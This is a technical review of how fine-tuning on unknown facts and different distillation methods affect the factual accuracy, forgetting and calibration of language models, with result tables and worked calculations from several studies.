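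The results are strong evidence that limited capacity doesn't explain the forgetting, because the model could store a million extra facts with little harm to the old ones. They also show that learned guessing can't be the main cause, since both kinds of places gave the model the same practice in answering questions about things it didn't know. But they don't refute Schulman's argument, which is about questions the model can't answer, because the held-out questions were ones it had known well. A model could forget through interference and also learn to guess about unfamiliar subjects, as Kang and colleagues' models learned to do.

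Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$, and a matrix $W$ stores the facts. The score of an answer is $u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One SFT step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

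$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle\,\langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. For a random identifier the overlap is smaller.

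The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when these changes add up enough to make another country more likely than "Italy". This is consistent with the greater losses on MaybeKnown facts, where the correct answer presumably has a smaller lead. The explanation simplifies by treating the subject vectors as fixed, and it predicts which facts have greater losses, but not how large the losses are.

It also suggests that confidence should fall somewhat along with accuracy, because the correct answer's lead shrinks before another answer overtakes it. The experiments did not test this, and whether confidence falls far enough to keep the model calibrated is unknown.

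### Ways to prevent the forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues tried several fixes on the mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 Unknown facts. The table gives the final accuracy on held-out old facts and on the new facts in the training set. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that seem most important for old knowledge.

| Method | Old facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
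| Penalty on all weight changes | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| SFT without the Unknown facts | 95.8% | not trained |

Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts because it prevented the model from learning the new ones. This method is useful for teaching a format or a style. It may not work as well in larger models. According to an appendix on the 7B and 8B models, preventing forgetting requires training only a single part of the attention block rather than the whole block, but the detailed results it cites show no such difference.

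Self-distillation allowed the model to learn nearly as many new facts as ordinary SFT while old facts fell only about 2 points from their peak. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model saved after one epoch on known facts, when it had learned the format but no new facts. Training then minimised

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\tau^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\tau \,\|\, p_\tau),$$

averaged over the positions in each training example. Here $q_\tau$ and $p_\tau$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The researchers used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

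The penalty works by preserving the probabilities of plausible answers. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, ordinary SFT lowered held-out accuracy by about 10 points. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced the drop to about 3 points, which was as good as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

Self-distillation should also affect confidence, as a short calculation shows. With $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1, the loss at a single position is lowest when the student gives the target token a probability of

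$$p = \frac{1 + q}{2},$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token. If the teacher gives the correct country a probability of 0.1, training leads the student towards 0.55, while ordinary SFT leads it towards 1. The temperature of 0.5 changes the exact figure, but it stays well below 1. The student can thus learn to give the new answer without becoming certain of it. On the new facts it would even be underconfident, since it answers 93% of them correctly. The paper reports only accuracy for these repairs, so their effect on calibration remains an open question.

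### From short answers to ordinary instruction data

These experiments exaggerate the problem in some ways. Half or more of the training examples may contain an unknown fact, each answer is only a name, and training often continues for dozens of epochs. Ordinary instruction data mix facts with advice, explanations and user-supplied text, and developers usually stop training much sooner.

Kaplan and colleagues checked whether forgetting also occurs with Alpaca. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples for five epochs and tested it on 229 facts that the original model knew well. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on these facts rose from 82.1% to 86.9% by the third epoch, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth. Accuracy ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

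The late fall resembles the one in the controlled experiments, but the evidence is weak. Ordinary SFT lost 2.6 points from the start of training, or about six of the 229 questions. No run removed the unknown facts, so the fall after the third epoch could have come from another kind of overfitting. Stopping early, as Gekhman and colleagues advise, would have avoided the fall in either case.

The mitigations had little effect on the quality of the answers. A language model judged responses to 200 instructions and rated them better than the reference answers 50.5% of the time after four epochs of ordinary SFT, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only training. The base model scored about 39%. Its score varied by about one percentage point between evaluations, so the first two results are about equal.

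There is better evidence that unknown facts matter in long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split 3,468 English answers from OpenAssistant into single claims and asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, several questions about each. The model could consistently recall 79% of the claims that required knowledge. The researchers used another model to remove the other 21% from the answers, then trained on the edited answers.

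On questions about 500 varied subjects, 76.6% of the claims from the model trained on the original answers were true, compared with 84.2% after training on the rewritten answers. For biographies of 500 people, the figure rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. Becker and colleagues also report the same effect when they varied only the share of known claims in otherwise identical data.

The gain in accuracy came with a considerable loss of coverage. The model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4, and the number of true claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. False claims fell by more than three quarters, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. Some of this change may come from refusals in the training data, because the rewriting model could replace an answer with a refusal when too little of it remained.

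The experiments with long answers support the finding that unknown facts in SFT data lead to more false claims. They don't show how much of the increase comes from forgetting, since a model can also invent details about people it never knew. They also don't measure confidence.

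## Choosing training examples by what the model already knows

Unknown facts in the training data can make a model less accurate, so researchers have tried removing them before SFT or changing when the model sees them. They have mostly judged the results by accuracy or the number of false claims. But Wang and colleagues measured calibration, as the previous section described, and found that ECE tended to rise with the share of known questions. Removing unknown facts could therefore make a model more overconfident even if it also makes the model more truthful.

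### Scoring familiarity

A typical filter works in four steps:

1. Show the base model a few worked examples of the answer format, then ask it each training question several times.
2. Check the answers against the reference. The share that are right is the question's familiarity score.
3. Use the score to drop the question, keep it, or move it to another point in training.
4. Run ordinary SFT on the result.

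Suppose the base model answers four questions ten times each and gets them right 0, 3, 7 and 10 times. The table shows what would happen to each question under different selection rules.

| Rule | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop questions the model never gets right | drop | keep | keep | keep |
| Keep questions it gets right at least half the time | drop | drop | keep | keep |
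| Keep questions it always gets right | drop | drop | drop | keep |
| Put familiar questions last | early | early | late | late |

Ten samples give only a rough score. A question that the model gets right 20% of the time still scores 0 out of 10 in about 11% of tests, since $0.8^{10} = 0.107$. A question it gets right 90% of the time scores a perfect 10 in 35% of tests, where it looks the same as one it always gets right. SliCK's 170 answers per question reduce this noise but take far more compute to generate.

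Scoring an example by the probability that the base model gives to the reference answer takes less compute, because it requires no sampling. However, that probability also depends on the answer's wording. In the example from the first section, the string "Canberra" had a probability of 0.36, although 80% of the sampled answers named Canberra.

Each claim in a long answer needs its own score. Becker and colleagues used a method called Recall Rewrite to edit the OpenAssistant answers. A second language model writes five questions about a claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

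This rule is stricter than it looks. If every wrong answer contradicts the claim, a claim with 3 right answers out of 10 always fails. One with 7 passes only if the three wrong answers fall on two questions rather than three, which happens a third of the time if they fall at random. If the answers are also independent, a claim is more likely to pass than fail only when the model gets it right more than 71% of the time. In practice the rule is somewhat looser, because irrelevant answers don't count as contradictions.

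### Well-known and little-known facts

A fact can appear in the pretraining data and still be hard for the model to recall. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compares fine-tuning on such facts with fine-tuning on well-known ones. It uses a subject's popularity on Wikipedia as a rough measure of how often the subject appears in pretraining text.

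In their controlled experiment, they took questions about countries, sports and occupations from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and kept only those with the most common answer of each type ("USA", "soccer" or "actor"). They then split these into a popular half, with subjects like Chrysler, and an unpopular half, with subjects like the actor Edwin Wallock. The two training sets therefore had the same types of question and the same answers.

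None of the test questions had the same answer as a training question. The model answered 44.5% of them correctly after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the unpopular half, compared with 20.1% without fine-tuning.

A model could fit either training set by answering "USA" to every question about a country, but this shortcut would always fail on the test. Training on the popular half seems to make the shortcut less likely, because the model already associates those subjects with the right answers. Ghosal and colleagues didn't record confidence, but if some models learned the shortcut, they were probably confident in their wrong test answers, since "USA" was always right in training.

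Ghosal and colleagues explain the result with a transformer that has a single attention layer. They define the strength with which it stores answer $a$ for subject $s$ and relation $r$ as

$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s),$$

where $\phi$ gives the vector for a token and $W_V$ is the matrix that holds the associations. When the subject points to the right answer less strongly than the question words do, a training step shifts attention from the subject to the question words. Other questions share those words, so the model pays less attention to their subjects too. A fact fails once attention to its subject drops below a threshold proportional to $1/S$, which means that weakly stored facts fail first.

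The experiments fit this account. Llama-7B paid less attention to the subject after training on the unpopular half. Training on either half gave similar accuracy on the most popular 20% of test questions, but the gap widened as the researchers included less popular ones. However, Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns barely changed when their model learned about new people, so attention may not explain the damage in every setting.

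On ordinary datasets, filtering helped modestly. Ghosal and colleagues used the base model's loss to rank the history questions in MMLU by familiarity. Llama-7B reached 61.4% accuracy when trained on the most familiar half, 58.8% when trained on all the questions, and 55.6% when trained on the least familiar half. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on the popular half worked about as well as training on the full dataset, or better. But training on a random half worked only slightly worse than training on the popular half, which suggests that the well-known facts in a mixed dataset offset much of the harm from the others.

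*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports the same ordering for LLaMA-7B. Training on known facts gave the best accuracy (33.0% exact matches), followed by a mixture of known and unknown facts, then unknown facts alone.

### Adding known examples at the end of training

If a few well-known facts offset much of the harm, adding some may be enough, without filtering the whole dataset. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining, while the other 1,000 remained unknown to it. They used half of the 2,000 for known examples in SFT and the other half for test questions.

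After SFT on examples about known people only, the model answered 54.0% of the test questions correctly, averaged over the four attributes. Dang and colleagues then replaced all the examples for one attribute with examples about unknown people. Accuracy on that attribute fell to 24.9% on average. On real questions from EntityQuestions, accuracy fell from 19.9% to 16.4%.

The researchers also replaced smaller shares of the known examples for one attribute with unknown ones. Accuracy fell slowly at first when the remaining known examples stayed in the data, but it fell sharply, even with few unknown examples, when the researchers removed them. The harm therefore depended less on the number of unknown facts than on whether the model also saw known facts of the same type.

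KnownPatch trains the model on unknown facts first and then on known ones, which make up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. The comparison model trains on the same examples in shuffled order. KnownPatch gave higher accuracy at every share. With 20% known examples, it came close to a model trained entirely on known facts, and slightly outperformed it on the real questions. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the final known examples left out, so its effect can't come only from practice on the same type of question.

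These results provide little evidence about ordinary instruction data, which already contain many facts the model knows. The test questions also covered only facts the model knew before SFT, so they don't measure how much of the new material it retained after the patch. Dang and colleagues measured exact-match accuracy, not confidence.

Similarity in wording could help a developer decide which examples need attention. When the model learned a reasoning task with unknown facts, performance fell by 17% to 19% on tasks with similar wording but by only 6% to 7% on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that new names do more harm when they look like familiar ones.

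### Letting the base model write the factual answers

Another way to avoid unknown facts is to replace human answers with the model's own. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first tried this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. It compared training text the model wrote alone with training text the model wrote with access to a search system. The results were scored with FActScore, the share of claims in a text that a fact-checking system can support.

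The search system raised the FActScore of the biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But a model trained on these more accurate biographies scored only 35.7%, compared with 37.9% for one trained on biographies written without search. This fits the idea that a correct training answer can harm a model that doesn't know the facts in it. However, the difference is only 2.2 points, and both trained models scored lower than the base model.

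FLAME sorts general instructions by whether they need facts. Those that don't, such as requests for stories, keep their human answers. For factual instructions, the base model sees five similar examples and writes ten answers, which replace the human answer. Lin and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 70B and 3,200 examples from OpenAssistant.

On biographies, FLAME's supervised stage raised FActScore from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while true claims fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. FActScore rose from 38.6% to 41.4% on one set of factual instructions but stayed about the same on another (54.4% and 54.2%). On general instructions, a language-model judge preferred the FLAME model's answers to those of the ordinary SFT model 51.2% of the time, so the answers were similar in quality.

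FLAME treats everything the base model writes as something it knows. But the base model's biographies had a FActScore of only 53.1%, so the answers it wrote for training probably contained many false claims too. SFT raises the probability of those claims, which could make the model more confident in its existing errors.

### Removing unfamiliar claims or flagging them

Uncertainty-aware instruction tuning (UNIT), from 2025, starts with human-written answers and scores each claim by the probability the base model assigns to it in context. One version, UNITcut, removes claims that score below a threshold. Another, UNITref, keeps the whole answer and trains the model to report its uncertainty after the answer.

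Becker and colleagues compared UNITcut with FLAME and their own methods, training Qwen3-4B on the same OpenAssistant requests each time. One of their methods, Evidence Rewrite, has the base model write the answers and removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The table gives results for 500 varied subjects and 500 biographies. Its numbers of false claims are calculated from the other figures and rounded.

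| Training answers | Subjects: share true | Subjects: true / false claims | Biographies: share true | Biographies: true / false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 8,059 / 2,460 | 36.0% | 5,061 / 9,000 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 / 2,920 | 34.0% | 5,066 / 9,830 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% | 8,111 / 1,880 | 45.1% | 5,043 / 6,140 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 / 1,950 | 42.3% | 3,663 / 5,000 |
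| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 / 1,160 | 56.2% | 2,561 / 2,000 |

FLAME did slightly worse than the original answers here, unlike in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. This may be because a 4B model makes more mistakes in its own text than a 70B model does. The gain from Evidence Rewrite supports this explanation, because that method also uses the model's own text but checks it first.

UNITcut removed about a third of the false claims in biographies and almost none of the true ones. Recall Rewrite had the highest share of true claims on both tests, but it lost coverage, as described in the previous section. So removing unfamiliar content doesn't always reduce the number of true claims, and the loss may depend on how strict the filter is and how often it replaces an answer with a refusal.

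To isolate the effect of known claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same requests, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The base model could recall none of the claims that required knowledge in one set, half in another and all in the third. The share of true claims in biographies was 39.1% with none, 39.5% with half and 51.8% with all, so almost all of the improvement came between half and all.

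Refusals rose in the same way, from 4 to 13 to 214 of the 500 biographies, even though the number of refusals in the training data stayed the same. When every training answer contains only known claims, a refusal is a clear sign of missing knowledge. Adding unknown claims to the answers means the model is trained both to refuse and to give specific answers when it lacks knowledge. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they compared "I don't know" answers that matched the gaps in the model's knowledge with ones that didn't.

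Some of the additional refusals are probably unnecessary. In one test, half of the questions were unanswerable because they asked about something invented. The Recall Rewrite model refused 79% of these, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. The published scores imply that it also refused 47% of the answerable questions, compared with 24% after ordinary SFT. Some of those may have been too hard for a 4B model, but it also refused 30 of 541 requests in an instruction-following test, most of them for creative writing.

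Flagging avoids this loss of content. A model trained on shortened answers still gives its remaining errors without hedging, but one trained with UNITref expresses some uncertainty, which researchers can compare with its accuracy. However, the flags reflect what the base model knew before SFT, so if SFT causes the model to forget some facts, it may present those without a warning. Becker and colleagues tested only the version that removes claims, so their comparison doesn't show which approach gives better calibration.

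### Choosing the most likely answer under the base model

Many datasets have several good answers to the same request, so one can select among answers without dropping any requests. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, do this with a method called GRAPE. It computes the probability of each answer under the base model and keeps the most probable answer or answers.

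The main controlled experiment used about 80,800 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Zhang and colleagues collected solutions from several models and filtered them by their final answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 41.5% across the benchmarks after training on the solutions GRAPE selected, compared with 38.8% after training on solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the pool, and 36.8% after training on the dataset's original solutions. It averaged 31.7% after training on three times as many solutions chosen at random.

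These benchmarks measure whether the model solves the problem and don't measure its calibration. GRAPE could either help or harm calibration. It could help because the selected answers already have high probability, so training changes the model less. If the base model is well calibrated, smaller changes should help it stay that way.

But GRAPE also favours whatever the model was already most likely to write. Suppose the base model solves a problem by one method 60% of the time and by another 40%. If GRAPE always selects the first, log loss is lowest when the model uses it every time. This is harmless if both methods lead to the same answer, but if they often lead to different answers, the model's sampling confidence will rise even if its accuracy doesn't.

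### Questions the model sometimes gets right

A strict filter removes examples that may be especially useful. Gekhman and colleagues got the best overall accuracy by training on facts the model recalled only some of the time, possibly because these gave it more to learn. If the model's probability for the right answer matches its score in the four-question example, the loss is almost zero for the question it always gets right, so training on that question teaches it little. For the question it gets right 7 times out of 10, the loss is 0.36 and the right answer is already its most common one, so training can strengthen an association that the model has but doesn't use reliably.

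Ghosal and colleagues got their best results by training on the more popular half of the facts, which seems to conflict with this. But that half probably includes many facts the model recalls only sometimes, so their results don't show that it would be better to keep only facts the model is sure of. Kaplan and colleagues left out facts of middling familiarity, so their comparison doesn't test this either.

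The evidence on accuracy therefore favors dropping questions the model never gets right over keeping only those it always gets right. Even the looser rule will drop some useful examples by mistake. With ten samples per question, it drops 35% of the facts the model recalls a tenth of the time.

### How a filter can cause overconfidence

Training only on questions a model gets right can make it overconfident, as the previous section explained. Whether this happens depends on how the filter selects the questions. Suppose a calibrated base model has a sampling confidence of 0.9 on 100 training questions and 0.6 on another 100. Its most common answer is then right on 90 of the first group and 60 of the second.

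If a filter keeps only the questions where that answer is right, 150 remain. Training on them pushes the model's confidence towards 1, but it will still be right on only 75% of new questions of the same kinds, so it could be overconfident by as much as 0.25.

Filtering questions by how often the model's answers agree, without checking whether they are correct, avoids the problem. Keeping only questions with a confidence of at least 0.8 leaves the first 100, of which the model gets 90 right. Log loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9, which matches the model's accuracy and is therefore calibrated. However, the training set still contains ten facts the model gets wrong.

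In theory, replacing the wrong cases with "I don't know" also works better than deleting them. For the first group, the loss is lowest when the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 and "I don't know" a probability of 0.1, so the answer's probability still matches how often it is right.

A test set of only known facts would hide the overconfidence, because high confidence is justified there. Dang et al. and Kaplan et al. both used such test sets to measure forgetting. To find out whether a filter harms calibration, researchers would have to compare confidence with accuracy on unfiltered questions.

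## What a student model inherits from a stronger teacher

Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, a calibrated teacher gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, so the first answer is right 70% of the time. The table shows what a student learns from this teacher with four kinds of training signal, if it fits each signal exactly.

| Training signal | Student's probabilities | Overconfidence gap |
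|---|---|---|
| The teacher's whole distribution | 70% / 30% | none |
| Many samples at temperature 1 | 70% / 30% | none |
| Many samples at temperature 0.5 | 84% / 16% | 14 points |
| The teacher's top answer | 100% / 0% | 30 points |

The student's loss is a proper scoring rule, so its probabilities match the frequencies in the training signal. Lowering the teacher's sampling temperature or keeping only its top answer changes those frequencies, though the loss is still a proper scoring rule. For example, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the teacher's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so if there are two possible answers, a probability of 0.7 becomes 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. The student can learn these frequencies from many similar questions with one sampled answer each, as long as it learns from them as a group and doesn't memorise them.

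Real students rarely match their teachers this well, because they are usually smaller and right less often. By definition, the overconfidence gaps of the two models are related by

$$\mathrm{gap}_S = \mathrm{gap}_T + (\mathrm{acc}_T - \mathrm{acc}_S) - (\mathrm{conf}_T - \mathrm{conf}_S),$$

where $T$ stands for the teacher, $S$ for the student, acc for accuracy and conf for mean confidence. A calibrated teacher's student therefore avoids an overconfidence gap only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

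Soft-label distillation should produce this fall in confidence. Suppose a well-calibrated teacher gives the same answer 90% probability on one kind of question and 50% on another, and the student can't tell the two kinds apart. If they are equally common, the student minimizes its loss by giving the answer 70% on both, and the answer is right 70% of the time overall. The student's probabilities are therefore less informative than the teacher's but just as well calibrated.

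### The whole distribution or the top token

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared students that learned from the teacher's whole next-token distribution with students that learned only from the token the teacher rated most likely. They trained teachers and students from scratch on English web text, so their results are about pretraining rather than SFT. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave its most likely next token, and counted the prediction as right if that token came next in the real text.

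The seven teachers differed in size, but all had an ECE between 0.004 and 0.006. Each student had 198 million parameters and trained on about 4 billion tokens. Students trained on their teacher's whole distribution were well calibrated, with small deviations at very low and very high confidence like those of their teachers. Students trained on only the teacher's top token were overconfident.

Students trained on the teacher's top token had lower ECE when the teacher was larger, though it remained high. This is probably because a larger teacher's top token is more often the actual next token. A small student may also be worse at predicting a large teacher's top token, which would lower the student's confidence.

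In a much longer run, ECE fell further for students trained on the teacher's whole distribution but rose for students trained only on its top token. (The paper gives the run's length as 128 billion tokens in one place and 512 billion in another.) More data thus brought each student closer to its training signal, which improved calibration only if the signal contained tokens at the right frequencies.

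The top-token students were calibrated at predicting the teacher's top choice. When such a student gave a token a probability of 80%, that token was the teacher's top choice about 80% of the time. The students trained on the teacher's whole distribution were underconfident by this standard, because the teacher's top choice is easier to predict than the next word of a real text.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that students trained on the teacher's whole distribution were less confident than the teacher, mainly on tokens where the teacher was most confident. The student and teacher distributions differed more as the teacher grew. A weaker student should be less confident on those tokens, and these students remained calibrated when measured against the text.

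### Keeping only the likely tokens

With the 32,168-token vocabulary in these experiments, storing a teacher's whole distribution takes about 129 kilobytes for every token of text, or roughly 260 petabytes for the whole web-text dataset. Developers can save space by keeping only the most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.

Rescaling the probabilities of the kept tokens so that they sum to 1 raises confidence. If those tokens had a total probability of 0.9, a token at 0.7 rises to 0.78, and a student that matches the rescaled probabilities will be overconfident by 8 percentage points. In the extreme case, only one token is kept and its probability always becomes 1.

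Busbridge and colleagues measured how much this shortcut raised the student's log loss. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens raised it by 0.11, and keeping the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of 0.9 raised it by 0.13. When they gave ordinary training on the real text 30% of the weight, the loss with 128 tokens came within 0.01 of the loss with the whole distribution. They did not report how much of these changes came from calibration.

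### A teacher that is already overconfident

The teachers in the web-text experiments were base models, which tend to be well calibrated. Developers who distil for a particular task often start with a chat model, which is usually overconfident. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher and an 86-million-parameter text classifier as the student. They measured confidence on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems with five answer options.

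The PROBE-KD method replaces the teacher's output with that of a probe, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations. The probe learned to predict the correct option from the activations in all 28 layers. The student then learned from the probe's probabilities, with 30% of the weight on the correct labels. The comparison student learned from the teacher's own probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
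|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 44.7% | 74.5% | 29.8 points |
| Student of the teacher | 26.6% | 48% | 21.4 points |
| Probe | 50.3% | 52% | 1.7 points |
| Student of the probe | 29.4% | 35.5% | 6.1 points |

Brown and Russell conclude that ordinary distillation passes the teacher's miscalibration on to the student, and that a student distilled from the probe inherits good calibration. The ordinary student was badly overconfident, but less so than its teacher, because its accuracy was 18 points lower and its confidence 26 points lower. The probe was nearly calibrated, but its student had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy than the probe did, because accuracy fell by 21 points and confidence by only 16.

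The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is a weak measure of calibration because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. ECE can't be smaller than the absolute value of this gap. The ordinary student was therefore certainly miscalibrated, with an ECE of at least 0.21. The student of the probe had an ECE of at least 0.06, but it could have been much higher.

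Both students were also close to chance, which is 20% with five options. A student that had learned nothing and gave every option 20% would have no gap. The probe also hardly helped the student solve more problems, since a student trained only on the correct labels reached 29.3%.

It is also unclear whether the improvement in calibration came from the teacher's internal activations. The probe was trained on the correct labels with log loss, a proper scoring rule, while the teacher's output was not corrected in this way. Adjusting the teacher's confidence using the same labels might have worked as well. Brown and Russell fine-tuned the teacher on the labels, which raised its accuracy to 52.3% and its student's to 27.8%, but they reported only accuracy for this comparison.

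### Lowering the teacher's confidence first

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct an overconfident teacher. It divides the teacher's logits by a constant greater than 1, which lowers its confidence without changing its top answer. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on image classifiers rather than language models.

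In one study, researchers distilled each of 17 teachers into two small networks using CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. For the two networks, the teacher's calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variance in student accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy explained only 68% and 56%. Because other differences between the teachers could account for this correlation, the researchers also changed the calibration of individual teachers by dividing their logits by 1.5, and most students became slightly more accurate.

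For two pairs of networks, they also reported the overconfident and underconfident parts of ECE separately. Subtracting the underconfident part from the overconfident part gives the overconfidence gap, and adding this gap to the accuracy gives the mean confidence. The table shows the results.

| Pair and teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's confidence |
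|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet to ShuffleNet, original | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 89.6% |
| ResNet to ShuffleNet, corrected | 79.4% | 78.8% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Two Wide ResNets, original | 75.6% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| Two Wide ResNets, corrected | 75.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% |

In both pairs, the student was about as confident as its teacher. The smaller Wide ResNet was also about as accurate as its teacher, so it inherited the teacher's gap between confidence and accuracy almost exactly, 11 points before the correction and 2 after it. ShuffleNet was 6 or 7 points less accurate than its teacher, and its gap was 17 points with the original teacher and 8 with the corrected one, although the corrected teacher had almost no gap.

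Soft-label distillation should have lowered ShuffleNet's confidence to match its accuracy. One likely reason it didn't is that the students saw the same training pictures for 240 epochs. A student can memorise the teacher's confident answers to those pictures and then be just as confident about new ones. The teacher had probably trained on the same pictures too, which would have made it more confident about them than about new ones. A teacher calibrated on test questions may therefore still give its student a miscalibrated training signal.

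### Correcting the teacher too much

*Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change to the teacher. Its method, calibrated uncertainty distillation (CUD), uses BERT, an older language model, to sort short texts into classes. The most detailed results are for Banking77, where the texts are bank customers' requests and the classes are 77 possible intents.

CUD first fine-tunes the teacher with a loss that favors spreading probability across classes when the teacher is wrong or unsure. If the teacher's top class is still wrong, CUD moves some of that class's probability to the correct one. The amount moved is the smaller of half the wrong class's probability and 0.7 times its lead over the correct class. For example, if the teacher gives a wrong class 0.8 and the correct class 0.1, these limits are 0.40 and 0.49, so CUD moves 0.40 and the student's target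 becomes 0.4 for the wrong class and 0.5 for the correct one.

The method raised a small student's average accuracy across five tasks from 88.2% to 92.5%. The researchers also report much better calibration on wrong predictions, with an ECE of 0.277 on Banking77, compared with 0.747 to 0.858 for three other distillation methods. But accuracy on wrong answers is always zero, so this ECE is just the model's mean confidence when it is wrong, and a model can lower it by being less confident about everything.

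The results for all predictions show that this happened. The table compares CUD's score with the best score among the three other methods. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all classes.

| Task | ECE, best other method | ECE, CUD | Brier score, best other method | Brier score, CUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 0.039 | 0.359 | 0.112 | 0.237 |
| CLINC150 | 0.021 | 0.394 | 0.067 | 0.228 |
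| TREC | 0.013 | 0.182 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| MASSIVE | 0.059 | 0.101 | 0.182 | 0.176 |
| AG News | 0.009 | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.095 |

CUD had the highest ECE of the four methods on every task and the best Brier score only on MASSIVE. The researchers attribute the high ECE to the student becoming underconfident, which they consider safer than overconfidence. On Banking77, the student's accuracy was above 91%, so an ECE of 0.359 implies a mean confidence below 60% if it was underconfident throughout. A user who acts only on answers with confidence above 80% would ignore many correct ones.

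Confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary distillation, with AUROC on Banking77 rising from 0.83 to 0.92. Rescaling the student's confidence after training might therefore make the model both calibrated and informative. Dividing the logits by 1.5 also left the image classifiers' students better calibrated, so the strength of the correction seems to matter. The tasks and networks differ too much to show which strength is best, so a developer would have to choose it by checking the student's calibration as well as the teacher's.

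### Choosing when to trust the teacher

CaRE-KD changes how the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, without changing the probabilities themselves. In *Distilling What Matters*, Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) designed it for language models that write whole answers. They started from an experiment in which a 3B student learned from a 7B teacher. The teacher's signal improved the student by a median of 4% where the teacher was confident, but by only 0.5% where it was uncertain.

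For each token, the method compares how concentrated the two models' distributions are. If the teacher's is more concentrated, the student minimises the forward KL divergence, as in ordinary soft-label distillation. Otherwise it minimises the reverse divergence. The method also skips a training step if the teacher's predictions vary a lot when random parts of its network are switched off, but the student's predictions are stable.

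The reverse divergence can make a student overconfident even if the teacher is calibrated. Suppose the teacher gives an answer 99% on one kind of question and 50% on another, and the student again can't tell the two kinds apart. With equal numbers of each, the forward divergence is lowest at the average of these probabilities, 74.5%, which is also how often the answer is right. The reverse divergence is lowest at

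$$\frac{\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.5}}{\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5}} = 0.91,$$

so the student is overconfident by 16 points. Busbridge and colleagues found a cost on web text as well. A 546-million-parameter student had a log loss of 2.42 with the forward divergence and 2.70 with the reverse.

Sengupta and colleagues argue that CaRE-KD has a calibrating effect, because a student that converges to its teacher must end up with the same entropy. But matching the teacher produces calibration only if the teacher is calibrated. Their analysis also shows that one version of the method gives the student an extra push towards higher confidence where the teacher is comparatively uncertain, which could make the student overconfident if the teacher's uncertainty is justified.

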